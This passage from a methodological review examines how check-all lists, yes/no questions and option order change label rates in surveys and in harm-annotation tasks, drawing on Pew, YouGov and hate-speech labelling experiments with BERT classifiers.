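The same study also has evidence on this objection, although Smyth and colleagues don't present it as a test. Some students answered the sports question with "fan" or "not a fan" instead of "yes" or "no". If people were drawn to the word "yes", removing it should have narrowed the gap. But students chose an average of 3.9 teams with the "fan" labels, compared with 3.6 with yes/no and 2.6 on the check-all list. On a question about student groups, changing the labels to "participate" and "not participate" lowered the average slightly, from 2.6 to 2.4, still well above the 1.9 on the check-all list.

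Lau and Kennedy tried to rule out acquiescence. They asked about events that people might find embarrassing or upsetting, such as treatment for addiction, and assumed that people would be more likely to hide these events than invent them. They also spelled out the answers, as in "Yes, has happened to me", because this discourages automatic agreement. The yes/no figures were still higher, so they concluded that these figures were more accurate.

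This argument works better for some events than for others. Few people would invent a bankruptcy in the family, so the rise from 27% to 37% probably reflects real bankruptcies that people given the list left out. But Pew's largest gap is for being overcharged by a mechanic, one of the events where false or doubtful yeses are easiest to imagine. Being overcharged isn't very embarrassing, many people enjoy complaining about it, and someone who paid a high bill may not know whether it was unfair.

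Nicolaas and colleagues found more direct signs of doubtful yeses when they interviewed 37 people after the main experiment about how they had reached their answers. They asked some interviewees about the yes/no questions on poverty. Almost all the answers given with little thought were yeses, and one person admitted, "To tell you the truth, I just clicked it." People who had thought about the question but were torn also tended to say "yes", and some of them wanted an answer between "yes" and "no". The interviews show that some yeses in the yes/no format mean little more than "possibly". We can't estimate from them how common such yeses are, because the researchers had deliberately recruited people who had earlier agreed with opposite statements.

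The number of yeses also depended on how people took the survey. On the poverty questions, people said "yes" to an average of 5.86 of the eight measures when interviewed face to face, 5.61 by telephone and 5.08 on the web. On the neighbourhood questions, telephone respondents said "yes" most often, and 23.2% of them said "yes" to everything, compared with 15.7% on the web. In 2008, Smyth and colleagues found almost no difference between telephone and web, but their respondents were all students at one university. Nicolaas and colleagues think some telephone respondents were probably agreeing too readily on the neighbourhood questions, while interviewers may have led people to think harder about the poverty questions. They still recommend the yes/no format until others have repeated their results, but advise caution with difficult or sensitive questions where "yes" is the socially acceptable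 answer.

Harm annotators usually work on a screen with no interviewer, which should reduce the social pressure to say "yes". It may not prevent careless yeses, since those in the poverty interviews came from people answering on the web. Respondent quality also matters. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* revisits research on acquiescence and political beliefs, and reports that an apparent effect disappeared in a larger, higher-quality survey panel. It attributes the original result to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and warns that attention checks don't fully solve the problem. A project that recruits anonymous crowdworkers could have the same problem.

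In harm annotation, though, the lazy answer may be "no". People in the British experiment said "yes" to well over half of the items, so "yes" was a natural default. Most of an annotator's 24 harm categories don't apply to most messages, so the annotator could get into the habit of clicking "no" for every category. If so, the yes/no format would produce fewer false yeses than it does in surveys, but also recover fewer of the labels that tick-all lists miss.

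### Why vague categories may be affected most

Pew had run a similar experiment in 2017, asking 4,867 adults which of several personal traits described them well. On the list, 44% ticked "honor and duty are my core values", but in the yes/no format, 78% said it described them. The statement also moved from fourth place to second, so here the format changed the ranking as well as the percentages. Lau and Kennedy say the reason for the large gap is unclear, but note that earlier research found stronger format effects for vague attitudes than for concrete behaviour.

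The Washington State surveys fit this pattern. In 2006, the gap was largest for a question about which of 12 descriptions fitted the campus, where the average rose from 4.4 to 6.6. It was smallest for a question about which of 13 possessions students had with them at university, where the average rose from 6.4 to 6.7. In the 2008 web survey, being a fan of various sports teams accounted for about three-quarters of the total gap across four questions. Being a fan is more a matter of degree than owning a television. But concrete questions can also produce a gap. Thomas and Klein found an average gap of 5.2 points when they asked people which kitchen appliances they owned.

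The format could affect vague options more because it changes what people compare them with. Someone who sees eight ways to reduce poverty on a list may tick the two or three that seem best. Asked about each one separately, the same person may agree that nearly all of them would help a little. Both answers can be careful, because people pick the strongest options from a list but judge each option against some minimum standard when asked about it separately. This would also explain why people who took their time over the poverty list still ticked so few measures.

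Many harm categories, such as harassment, manipulation or unethical behaviour, are matters of degree. On a list, an annotator might see the landlord message as mainly deceptive and leave "Threat" blank because losing a parking space seems minor compared with the lie. If a separate question asked whether the message contains a threat, the same annotator might say "yes". Categories with sharper boundaries, such as malware, leave less room for this kind of inconsistency. We therefore expect the question format to change label rates most for the vaguest harms, where it is also hardest to say which answer is correct. We infer this from surveys in which people mostly described themselves or gave opinions, and annotators with written definitions may be more consistent.

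An instruction can push annotators towards ticking every category that applies or only the strongest ones. The Aegis 2.0 rule to select the minimum set of categories is close to choosing only the strongest, so a higher label rate under that rule wouldn't necessarily be an improvement.

### Higher counts and accurate answers

Very few experiments have outside data to check whether the answers are correct. Smyth and colleagues acknowledge that they had none, as do Thomas and Klein. Callegaro and colleagues describe the few studies that had such data as inconclusive.

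In 2023, the polling firm YouGov asked Americans which of 12 drinks they had ever tried, and included water as a check. In the yes/no format, 99% said they had tried water, but only 93% ticked it on the tick-all list, including 84% of adults under 30. When YouGov asked people directly whether they had owned a smartphone, 90% said yes. When it asked them to select everyone they knew who had owned one, including themselves, only 75% selected themselves. The 90% figure was closer to census data and other surveys.

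These checks show that people answering from a list leave out things that are plainly true. They can't show whether the yes/no format also produces false yeses, because everyone has drunk water and a person who says "yes" to everything gets that question right. To catch such people, YouGov would have had to include a drink that doesn't exist.

Simple arithmetic on the other experiments can narrow down the explanation for the gap. If the yes/no figure is correct, people given the list left out true cases. If the list figure is correct, people answering yes/no said yes to options that don't apply to them. The table shows how common each mistake would have to be to account for the whole gap. The poverty item comes from Nicolaas and colleagues, and the others come from Lau and Kennedy.

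| Item | Check-all | Yes/no | Share of true cases the list missed, if yes/no is correct | Share of other people who falsely said yes, if the list is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to pay a bribe | 4% | 6% | 33% | 2% |
| Denied health insurance coverage | 13% | 19% | 32% | 7% |
| Bankruptcy in the family | 27% | 37% | 27% | 14% |
| Job loss in the family and a struggle to find another | 51% | 63% | 19% | 24% |
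| Overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman | 36% | 52% | 31% | 25% |
| "Honor and duty are my core values" | 44% | 78% | 44% | 61% |
| More trade union rights would reduce poverty | 5% | 26% | 81% | 22% |

Indiscriminate yes-saying can't explain much of Pew's 2018 result. If a fixed share of people said "yes" to everything, they would add the most false yeses to rare events, because few people can truthfully say yes to those. But the figure for bribes rose by only 2 points, so at most about 2% of people did this. On the question about job loss, the same 2% would add only about 1 point to a 12-point gap. YouGov also found no clear difference between formats for the rarest traits it asked about, such as being vegetarian. However, the trade union item gained 21 points despite being the least popular option on the list, so false or half-hearted yeses could have played a much larger part in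 that experiment.

Most of the gap for concrete events is therefore probably due to people failing to tick items that apply. The experiments show only that the yes/no format gives higher counts for opinions and vague traits.

Rare harms are a harder case even when their definitions are clear. Suppose annotators apply a category to 4% of messages on a check-all form and 6% on a yes/no form. They may have missed a third of the true cases on the check-all form. But they would produce the same increase by wrongly clicking "yes" on about 2% of the remaining messages, which is a plausible error rate. Both explanations fit the two label rates, so someone would have to reread the messages that received the label on only one of the forms to tell which is right.

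## Why the top of the list gets more ticks

People leave some applicable options unticked in check-all lists, and the order of the options affects which ones they miss. Survey researchers call it a primacy effect when people choose an option more often because it is near the top of a list, and a recency effect when they choose it more often because it is near the bottom. If annotators showed a primacy effect, the categories at the bottom of the form would lose the most labels.

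### How order can change an answer

Krosnick and Alwin (1987) proposed that people reading a list think hardest about the first few options, because by the time they reach the later ones their minds are occupied with the earlier ones. In their account, people also tend to look for reasons to choose an option rather than reasons to reject it, so thinking more about an option usually makes them more likely to choose it. The early options then become the standard for judging the rest. Someone who is satisficing may also take the first acceptable option and stop reading. Krosnick and Alwin expected this to happen most often on long lists where several options seem about equally suitable.

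On the check-all form for the landlord message, an annotator might reject "Violence" and tick "Deception". "Threat" may then seem too weak to tick, because they are comparing it with "Deception", which fits very well. If they stop there, they also omit "Privacy violation", at the bottom of the list, because they never read it.

Spoken lists tend to produce recency effects instead. A listener can't dwell on the first option because the interviewer moves straight to the second. Interviewers usually pause longest after the last option, so listeners have the most time to think about it, and it is also freshest in their memory. Annotators normally read their categories on a screen, so a primacy effect is more likely.

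Höhne and Lenzner (2015) describe a rival model in *Investigating response order effects in web surveys using eye tracking*, in which extra attention helps options that prompt agreeable thoughts and hurts those that prompt disagreeable ones. The two explanations make different predictions about categories that don't apply. If annotators take the first acceptable option, moving "Self-harm" to the top of the form could add a few false ticks but wouldn't remove any. In the rival model, the move could reduce false ticks, because annotators would have more time to notice that the landlord message has nothing to do with self-harm.

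### Thirteen qualities in a child

Krosnick and Alwin tested their explanation in the 1984 General Social Survey. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were the most desirable in a child. About two-thirds of the respondents saw the usual order, which began with good manners and ended with being a good student. The others saw the same list in reverse. The analysis covered 1,351 people, and the six qualities that moved furthest all did better near the top:

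| Quality | Places on the two cards | Chosen when near the top | Chosen when near the bottom | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1st, 13th | 26.4% | 10.1% | 16.3 |
| Is a good student | 1st, 13th | 16.4% | 6.5% | 9.9 |
| Tries hard to succeed | 2nd, 12th | 19.1% | 14.6% | 4.5 |
| Is interested in how and why things happen | 2nd, 12th | 24.9% | 17.9% | 7.0 |
| Is honest | 3rd, 11th | 65.7% | 48.4% | 17.3 |
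| Is considerate of others | 3rd, 11th | 39.5% | 24.9% | 14.6 |

All six differences were statistically significant. Most qualities in the middle of the list, which moved only a few places, changed little. Switching between check-all and yes/no questions hardly changes how options rank, but reversing this list moved good manners from the fifth most popular quality to the eleventh.

The effect was stronger among people with less education and a smaller vocabulary, as the theory of satisficing predicts. In that group, the effect was significant for all six qualities, compared with only one among people with more education and a larger vocabulary. Respondents who saw the usual order were better educated than those who saw the other order, and Krosnick and Alwin think this made the order effect look smaller than it was.

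The experiment differs from harm annotation in two ways. Everyone had to choose exactly three qualities, so extra choices at the top of the list meant fewer for the rest. An annotator with a check-all list can stop after one tick, so a primacy effect can reduce the total number of labels as well as shift them between categories. Questions about values also have no correct answers, so the results can't show whether people overrated the early qualities or overlooked the later ones. In harm annotation, overrating early categories would produce false labels, and overlooking later ones would produce omissions.

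The interviewers next asked the same people for the three least important qualities, and the order of the qualities on the card made almost no difference. Krosnick and Alwin suggest this was because people already knew the list and had three fewer options to consider. If familiarity explains the result, experienced annotators may show little primacy effect. But the second question may also have been easier. About 75% of people put the same quality, acting like a boy or a girl, among their bottom three, and people with an obvious answer in mind have less reason to rely on the order of a list.

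### What people look at

Choices alone can't show whether people skipped the later options or read and rejected them. Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues (2008), in *Eye-Tracking Data*, recorded people's eye movements as they answered a web survey. People spent more time looking at the first few options than at those near the end, and Galesic and colleagues say this helps explain why people favour early options whatever their content. Kaminska and Foulsham (2014), in *Real-world Eye-tracking in Face-to-face and Web Modes*, summarise the figures from this small study. On a list of 12 options, about 10% of people never looked at the last two, and people looked longer at the first half of the list and tended to choose from it. Across the questions, 75–80% of people skipped at least one option.

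The 10% figure suggests that skipping the bottom of a list explains only part of the primacy effect. If a tenth of people never see an option, and they would have ticked it as often as everyone else, it should lose about a tenth of its ticks. "Good manners" lost about 60% of its ticks when it moved from first place to last. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but most of that loss probably came from people who saw the option and gave it less thought or compared it with something they had already chosen. Making harm annotators scroll to the end of the list might therefore recover only some of the missing ticks.

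Höhne and Lenzner separated the effect of position on attention from the effect of wording. They asked 84 people in Germany to answer questions on six-point scales, which started with "agree strongly" for half of the participants and "disagree strongly" for the other half. When the scale ran down the screen, both groups looked at the top three answers more often than the bottom three. In one group, participants' eyes rested on the top half an average of 2.5 times and the bottom half 1.8 times. In the other, the averages were 3.0 and 1.5. Position must have mattered, because the same words got more attention at the top than at the bottom.

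It is less clear that the extra attention changed people's answers. People who looked longer at the first half of a scale were generally more likely to choose from it, but they also look at an answer because they are about to click on it. The order of the scale had no significant effect on the answers. Höhne and Lenzner calculate that they would have needed about 250 people in each group to detect differences of the size they saw.

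Agreement scales are also easier to skim than harm taxonomies, because someone who reads "agree strongly" at the top can guess what is at the bottom. A new annotator who sees violence at the top of a harm list has to read to the end to find out that the last category is privacy. Order effects could therefore be larger for harm categories, at least until annotators know the list.

Working alone on a screen may make people more likely to skip options. Kaminska and Foulsham gave 12 volunteers in their early twenties the same health questions, either on a website or from an interviewer who handed them cards listing the answer options. The odds of never looking at the bottom two of the four options were over five times higher on the web. Twelve people are too few for a reliable estimate, but most annotators work in conditions closer to those of the web survey.

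Long taxonomies may also not fit on one screen. Galesic and colleagues found that people were reluctant to pay attention to options hidden at first. According to *The influence of web based questionnaire presentation variations on survey cooperation*, Tourangeau, Crawford and colleagues found a primacy effect in web surveys in 2004, but in drop-down menus it mattered more whether an option was visible at the start. On a form with 24 categories, the last few could be at the bottom of the list and out of sight.

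### Order effects in the two formats

The yes/no format should reduce the primacy effect, because people have to answer for every option and can't stop at the first one that fits. Lau and Kennedy tested this in Pew's 2017 and 2018 experiments. They varied the order of the options between respondents and calculated:

primacy effect = share choosing whichever option came first − share choosing whichever option came last

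A positive result means that people favoured the top of the list, and a negative one the bottom. The measure works only if researchers randomise the order of the options. Each option then comes first about as often as last, so a popular option raises both shares equally and its popularity cancels out.

| What the list covered | Check-all (points) | Yes/no (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal traits | 14.4 | −1.4 |
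| Political traits | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Bad experiences, respondent or family | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Bad experiences, respondent only | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Only the list of personal traits shows what the theory predicts. On the family list, the yes/no format left the primacy effect almost unchanged, even though it produced more yeses for every event. So people who have to answer every question may still give the last one less thought than the first. The smaller figures may not mean much, because with roughly 2,300 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 2 points.

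It isn't obvious why the personal traits behaved so differently. They include the statement about honour and duty that gained 34 points in the yes/no format, so vague descriptions may be especially sensitive to both order and format. Political traits such as being an environmentalist are also matters of degree, yet they showed almost no order effect in either format. People may already know whether they think of themselves as environmentalists and so rely less on the list to work out an answer. But people also know whether someone in their family has gone bankrupt, and the family list did show an effect.

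Lau and Kennedy then examined 40 check-all questions and 25 yes/no questions from 21 Pew surveys from 2015 to 2018. The average primacy effect was 3 points for check-all and 0 for yes/no. The questions in the two formats differed in topic and possibly in length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. If Pew tended to use check-all for longer lists, list length could have caused the difference. Lau and Kennedy conclude that the yes/no format is, if anything, less prone to primacy effects, but that the difference is usually small and inconsistent.

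The averages may hide a larger effect among people who answer quickly. Smyth and colleagues gave some students lists in the original order and others the same lists in reverse. On eight of the ten questions tested, students who spent no more than the average time on a check-all list were significantly more likely to tick an option when it was among the first three than when it was among the last three. Among slower students, this was true of only one question. The slower group included only about a third of the students, so tests on it were less likely to detect an effect, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

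This result is better evidence of satisficing than the low number of ticks from fast respondents, because a student to whom few options apply has no reason to prefer the top of the list. However, Nicolaas and colleagues found no such preference among their faster respondents. Smyth and colleagues don't report a matching test for the yes/no format, so we can't tell from their article whether quick answers in that format also favour the top.

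### A harm taxonomy in one fixed order

Projects that show every annotator the same list can't calculate a primacy effect, because each category only ever appears in one place. Its label rate then depends both on how common the harm is and on how often annotators notice it in that position. If there are no false ticks:

label rate = true share of examples with the harm × share of those cases that annotators tick

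Suppose "Violence" is at the top of the list with a label rate of 9%, and "Privacy violation" is at the bottom with 6%. Annotators may have ticked 90% of the true cases of each harm, in which case violence is in 10% of the messages and privacy violations are in 6.7%. But the dataset would look the same if both harms were in 10% of the messages and annotators ticked 90% of the violence and only 60% of the privacy violations.

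The survey about children shows how large this error can be. On the usual card, 26.4% of people chose good manners and 6.5% chose being a good student, a gap of 19.9 points. On the reversed card, being a good student led by 6.3 points. Averaging the two cards gives good manners a lead of 6.8 points, so about two-thirds of the original gap came from the order. A researcher who used only the usual card could not have known this.

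Designers might reasonably put the gravest harms first, so that annotators are less likely to miss them, or the most common first, so that annotators can work faster. If the most common harms come first, a primacy effect will exaggerate the difference in label rates between common and rare harms, which will make the order seem right. If the gravest come first, they will look more common relative to milder harms than they are. If the BeaverTails labelling screen put child abuse last, as the written guidelines do, that position could have lowered the category's label rate, though the effect might have been small because child abuse is hard to overlook.

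Adding annotators doesn't solve the problem if they all see the same order. They will tend to miss the same categories, so a majority vote will keep the omissions. Agreement between annotators may even look good, because they all left the same boxes blank.

### What shuffling does to omissions

If a project shuffles the list for each annotator, every category appears about equally often in each position. Suppose annotators tick 90% of true cases for the category at the top of a six-item list, and this falls evenly to 60% for the category at the bottom. With shuffling, they would tick an average of 75% of true cases for every category. If violence and privacy violations were each in 10% of the messages, both would have a label rate of 7.5%. The project could compare them fairly, but a quarter of the labels for each would still be missing. Krosnick and Alwin pointed out that in surveys, too,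 shuffling turns the order effect into random error but still distorts each person's answers.

Shuffling can increase the total number of omissions. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 messages, 200 contain violence and 40 contain privacy violations. With violence fixed at the top of the list and privacy at the bottom, annotators would miss 20 cases of violence and 16 privacy violations, a total of 36. With a shuffled list, they would miss 50 and 10, a total of 60. Shuffling would recover 6 labels for the rarer harm but lose 30 for the more common one, because violence would no longer always be at the top.

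Shuffling also works less well with a small team. Aegis 2.0 had twelve annotators, and if each had kept one random order throughout, some categories would probably have been near the top more often than others by chance. A new order for every message would even this out. If the project also recorded each order, it could calculate the primacy effect for its own categories.

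## Experiments that changed the labelling screen

Most of the evidence on lists and yes/no questions comes from people answering surveys, and annotators may behave differently. In two experiments, published in 2022 and 2023, a group of survey and machine-learning researchers gave annotators the same tweets on different forms. Both experiments used only two labels, hate speech and offensive language, so they are better tests of question format than of long lists.

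### One choice or two questions

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, studied how the structure of a hate speech task affects the labels people assign. They recruited 1,007 annotators through Prolific, a website where people take part in online studies for pay, and each annotator labelled 20 tweets. According to Eckman, Beck and colleagues, in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, a slide presentation of the same experiment, there were three forms, each with or without a "don't know" option:

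- One screen asked annotators to click the category that "best applies": hate speech, offensive language or neither.
- Another form asked whether the tweet contained hate speech. Only annotators who said "no" were then asked about offensive language.
- The last form asked whether the tweet contained offensive language. Only annotators who said "yes" were then asked about hate speech.

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) give the label rates in *Annotation Sensitivity*. The last column of this table is the remainder after subtracting these rates, and it should be almost entirely "neither".

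| Form | Hate speech | Offensive language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, one choice | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Two screens, offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

Annotators used the offensive language label more on one screen than on two. This only appears to contradict the survey research, because the experiment did not compare a check-all list with independent questions. On the single screen, people could choose only one category. On the two-screen form that asked about hate speech first, annotators who marked a tweet as hateful were not asked about offensive language.

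When offensive language came first, annotators could mark a tweet as hateful only after saying it was offensive. At least 39.3% of the answers to the first question must therefore have been "yes", so the 33.8% can only be tweets that annotators called offensive but not hateful. In these figures, each tweet has at most one of the two labels on all three forms, so the experiment can't show whether a check-all list loses second labels.

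When the form asked about hate speech first, answering "yes" finished the tweet, and annotators marked more tweets as hateful than on the other forms. When it asked about offensive language first, answering "no" finished the tweet, and the share of tweets with neither label rose to about 27%. Both changes favour the answer that saves a click, so annotators may have been avoiding extra questions, as respondents do with filter questions in surveys.

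However, effort isn't the only possible reason. An annotator might consider a politely worded tweet hateful but not offensive. On the form that asked about offensive language first, that person would have answered "no" and had no chance to record the hate speech.

The order of the tweets had a larger effect than the form. Annotators labelled a set of moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful ones, but only 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. This is a contrast effect, in which people judge something by comparison with what they have just seen. Researchers who tested two forms with the tweets in different orders could easily mistake a contrast effect for an effect of the form.

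### Five forms for the same 3,000 tweets

Kern and colleagues ran a closer test of the check-all format. They used 3,000 of the 25,000 tweets that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017. In November and December 2022, they recruited 917 annotators in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five forms. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and each tweet was labelled by three different people on each form. This produced 44,900 annotations after the researchers dropped two people's corrupted data.

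| Form | What annotators did | Offensive language | Hate speech | Labels per 100 annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ticked one label, both or "neither" on a single screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 78 |
| B | Judged each tweet on two screens, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 88 |
| C | Judged each tweet on two screens, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 87 |
| D | Judged all their tweets for hate speech, then all of them again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 88 |
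| E | Judged all their tweets for offensive language, then all of them again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 91 |

Form A, the check-all list, produced the lowest rate for both labels, 6.1 percentage points below the average of the other four forms for offensive language and 4.0 points below it for hate speech. If the other forms were right, annotators using the list missed about 11% of the labels that applied. The survey experiments reviewed by Callegaro and colleagues imply a loss of about 30%. A smaller loss makes sense because an annotator is unlikely to overlook one of only two labels. The loss might be larger with longer lists, as it was in Thomas and Klein's experiment, but Kern and colleagues did not test this.

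Some of the differences between forms may be due to chance. Each form had only about 180 annotators, and some people apply labels more freely than others. In the 2022 experiment, differences between annotators explained 3% of the variation in labels. If the same was true here, a gap of roughly 2 points between two forms could easily arise by chance. By that standard, the list was clearly behind every other form on offensive language, but its 1.4-point gap with form C on hate speech could be due to chance.

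Kern and colleagues report that hate speech was significantly less common on form C than on form B, with a difference of only 1.4 points and a t-statistic of 5.93. A simple calculation that treats every annotation as independent gives a t-statistic of about 2. Accounting for each person having labelled many tweets would normally lower that figure further.

The tweets were also harder than a typical sample. Kern and colleagues deliberately included many that the original annotators had disagreed on, and the three earlier labels differed for 64% of the selected tweets. The form is less likely to change how people label clear-cut tweets, so the gap might be smaller in an ordinary dataset.

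### Which tweets got the labels

Two forms can produce similar label rates even when annotators apply the labels to different tweets. To check for this, Kern and colleagues took the majority label for each tweet on each form and compared the forms using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

On offensive language, agreement between the list and each of the other four forms was 0.629 to 0.655, lower than the 0.695 to 0.740 among those four. On hate speech, agreement was lower for every pair, from 0.477 to 0.596, and the list was not unusual. Its agreement with form B was the highest of any pair, and form E had the lowest agreement with the other forms.

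Different people labelled the tweets on each form, so the majority labels would have differed somewhat even if everyone had used the same form. Kern and colleagues did not give one form to two groups to measure how much disagreement to expect, so the nearest substitute is the disagreement among the four two-screen forms. Compared with that baseline, the list changed which tweets annotators called offensive, but there is little sign that it had a distinctive effect on which ones they called hateful.

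### What models learned from each form

Kern and colleagues then used the labels from each form to train classifiers based on BERT, a 2018 language model that was still common in hate speech research in 2023 but is now several generations old. They trained the models on 2,250 tweets and tested them on the other 750. They kept all three annotations for each tweet instead of using a majority vote, and averaged the results of ten training runs.

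They measured performance in two ways. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of labelled tweets that the model catches and the share of unlabelled tweets that it correctly leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen labelled tweet than to an unlabelled one. These are the results on a test set that combined the labels from all five forms:

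| Form used for training | Offensive language, balanced accuracy | Offensive language, AUC | Hate speech, balanced accuracy | Hate speech, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (check-all list) | 0.772 | 0.846 | 0.690 | 0.806 |
| B | 0.792 | 0.866 | 0.704 | 0.803 |
| C | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.681 | 0.800 |
| D | 0.797 | 0.857 | 0.701 | 0.801 |
| E | 0.794 | 0.863 | 0.696 | 0.794 |

Models trained on the list were the worst at predicting offensive language on both AUC and balanced accuracy. For hate speech, they had the highest AUC, by 0.003, but came fourth on balanced accuracy. Kern and colleagues write that training on the list gave the highest performance for hate speech, which is true only of AUC.

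Kern and colleagues report that the model trained on the list had the lowest performance on offensive language across all the test sets, including the one labelled with the list. This suggests that the list's labels were harder to learn from, as we would expect if annotators had left out some labels inconsistently. If people using the list had only had a different idea of what counts as offensive, the model should have done well on labels from other people who used it. Its low score on the combined test set could have had either cause, because the scores measure agreement with annotators and four-fifths of the annotations in that set came from the two-screen forms.

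Even so, the result depends on one group of 184 people who used the list. Repeating the training ten times reduces the effect of random variation in training, but not the effect of which people were recruited.

Models tested by Kern and colleagues scored higher on hate speech labels from the list than on labels from any other form. This may be because annotators using the list marked only the most blatant hate speech, which any model would recognise more easily. If so, a high score could partly reflect how few difficult cases the annotators had labelled. Kern and colleagues did not check this.

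The models' predictions support the view that the list had a systematic effect on the labelling of offensive language. Models trained on the four two-screen forms agreed closely with one another (0.861 to 0.901), but less with the model trained on the list (0.679 to 0.754). Random mistakes tend to average out during training, which may be why the two-screen models agreed more than the annotators had, but the difference from the list model remained. For hate speech, all the agreement figures were between 0.751 and 0.839, and the list again did not stand out.

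Kern and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of neural network. With these models, the list did not give the lowest score for offensive language (0.747, against 0.734 for form D), so the disadvantage of training on the list may depend partly on the model. It is unclear what this score measures, because half of the table in their appendix repeats figures for BERT, apparently by mistake.

### Why the list produced fewer labels

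Kern and colleagues suggest that annotators may have satisficed by ticking one label when both applied. They also point out that hate speech came first in the list, so order could have contributed. If people had ticked the first acceptable option and stopped, the list should have reduced the labels for offensive language but not for hate speech. But the rate for hate speech was 13% below the average of the other forms, and the rate for offensive language was 11% below it, so a primacy effect can't explain the whole loss. People may instead have ticked whichever label seemed to fit best.

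Kern and colleagues also mention distinction bias, the tendency to pay too much attention to the differences between things seen side by side. This bias could lead even a careful annotator to tick only the best-fitting label. An annotator who sees both labels together may try to decide whether a tweet is hateful or merely offensive, but may think that both apply when asked about each label separately. Survey respondents may do something similar when they pick only the strongest options from a list.

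The instructions may have encouraged annotators to choose between "hate speech" and "offensive language". They defined offensive language as language that is highly offensive "but does not meet the requirements of hate speech". Taken literally, this means no tweet can be both, although the tutorial described some tweets as both and gave an example. An annotator who ticked only "hate speech" could have been following the definition, so some of the missing labels may not be omissions. Annotators may also have been more likely to remember this rule when the labels appeared together in a list than when they appeared on separate screens.

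Kern and colleagues acknowledge that they should have included a version of the list with the options reversed, to estimate the order effect. A single screen with two yes/no questions would also have been a useful comparison, because annotators using the list saw each tweet once while everyone else saw it twice. The additional labels could have come from the yes/no format, from showing one question at a time or from seeing the tweet a second time. A project that put 24 yes/no questions on one screen would benefit only if the format itself contributed.

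Kern and colleagues also had no independent check on the additional labels, so some may be false yeses. They did not treat the original 2017 labels as correct, and they note that hate speech may have no single right answer. Their experiment is good evidence that the form changes how many labels people give, but weaker evidence that the higher rates are more accurate.

Eckman and Kreuter co-wrote two papers that describe the experiment differently. The 2023 article concludes that none of the five forms was clearly superior. In the 2024 position paper, Eckman and colleagues present the experiment as a clear example of a survey finding that carries over to labelling and improves training data. They compare the list with form B, whose models did better on three of the four measures above.

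Separate questions consistently produced more labels and better BERT models for offensive language. But for hate speech, models trained on form C had lower balanced accuracy than models trained on the single-screen list. Kern and colleagues suspect that this list is the most common form in practice because it takes fewer clicks, so even a small disadvantage would affect many datasets.

### Whether annotators get tired

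In Forms D and E, people went through the same tweets twice, once for each label. They applied each label less often when it came second. The rate for offensive language was 59.0% in the first round and 54.4% in the second. For hate speech, it was 33.5% in the first round and 31.8% in the second, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Models also predicted the offensive language labels less well when those labels came from the second round.

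Kern and colleagues think that fatigue may have caused the drop on form D, though they did not test this. Fatigue explains the drop better than the possibility that people who had already marked a tweet as hateful saw no need to mark it as offensive too. If that were the cause, the rate should also have dropped on form B, where the question about offensive language came immediately after the one about hate speech. The rate on form B was 58.8%, about the same as when offensive language came first.

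*Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*, a set of slides by Eckman, Kern and colleagues, gives motivated misreporting and fatigue as possible explanations for the results. Motivated misreporting seems less likely in this experiment, because annotators using forms B to E answered both questions about every tweet whatever their first answer, so a false "no" would not have saved them any work. It is a more plausible explanation for the 2022 results, because one of the answers ended the questions about that tweet.

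Annotators may also change their behaviour within a single round. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, a 2024 follow-up by Beck, Eckman and three co-authors, estimated how the chance of assigning a label changed with the number of tweets a person had already labelled. It found the slight but statistically significant fall in label rates over a session that Beck reports.

According to Eckman and colleagues, the study's design could not show why the rate fell. Annotators may have got bored and missed more labels, or learned to apply the definitions more strictly and added fewer false ones. They may also have got used to abusive language.

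### Asking what kind of hate speech it is

Asking for more detail on a form can also affect the basic verdict. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) asked 109 MTurk workers to label tweets for misogynistic hate speech. Workers first labelled 15 tweets as "hate speech" or "not hate speech". They then labelled 15 different tweets using six options: five types of hate speech, such as sexualised abuse, and "not hate speech".

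The researchers had also labelled the tweets themselves, with a specialist in anti-discrimination and media law making the final decisions. Their published counts make it possible to compare the workers' verdicts with these expert labels:

| Tweets | Workers who said hate speech, two options | Workers who chose any type of hate speech, six options |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36% | 59% |
| Hateful according to the experts | 50% | 75% |
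| Not hateful according to the experts | 28% | 50% |

With six options, workers marked many more of the tweets that the experts considered hateful, but also far more of the others. Their agreement with the experts on whether a tweet was hateful fell from 64% to 59%. Someone who looked only at the label rate, or only at the tweets the experts considered hateful, would have concluded that the detailed form worked better.

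One explanation is that the named types reminded people of things they would not otherwise have counted. In separate interviews with nine workers, one said that earlier jobs had taught her to expect "true hate speech" to involve calls for violence. Someone with that expectation might answer "not hate speech" on the two-option form, but choose "other contemptuous speech" when the form offers it.

Careless clicking could have had a similar effect. A worker who clicked at random would choose hate speech half the time with two options but five times out of six with six. Workers' agreement on whether a tweet was hateful was very low on both forms, with an alpha of about 0.15, so random answers may have been common. Workers also averaged only 15.2 seconds per tweet with six options, compared with 14.3 with two.

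All the workers used the two-option form first, so practice or the tweets they had already seen could also have caused the increase. Label rates tended to fall slightly during a session, though, which would have made the increase smaller.

The workers were especially poor at choosing the type of hate speech. When the experts considered a tweet hateful, workers chose the same type as they did only 24% of the time, compared with about 17% for random clicking. Several categories had similar definitions and everyone had to pick one, so not all of the mismatches were omissions. But the result suggests that dividing a broad harm into narrower ones can produce more labels without making them reliable.

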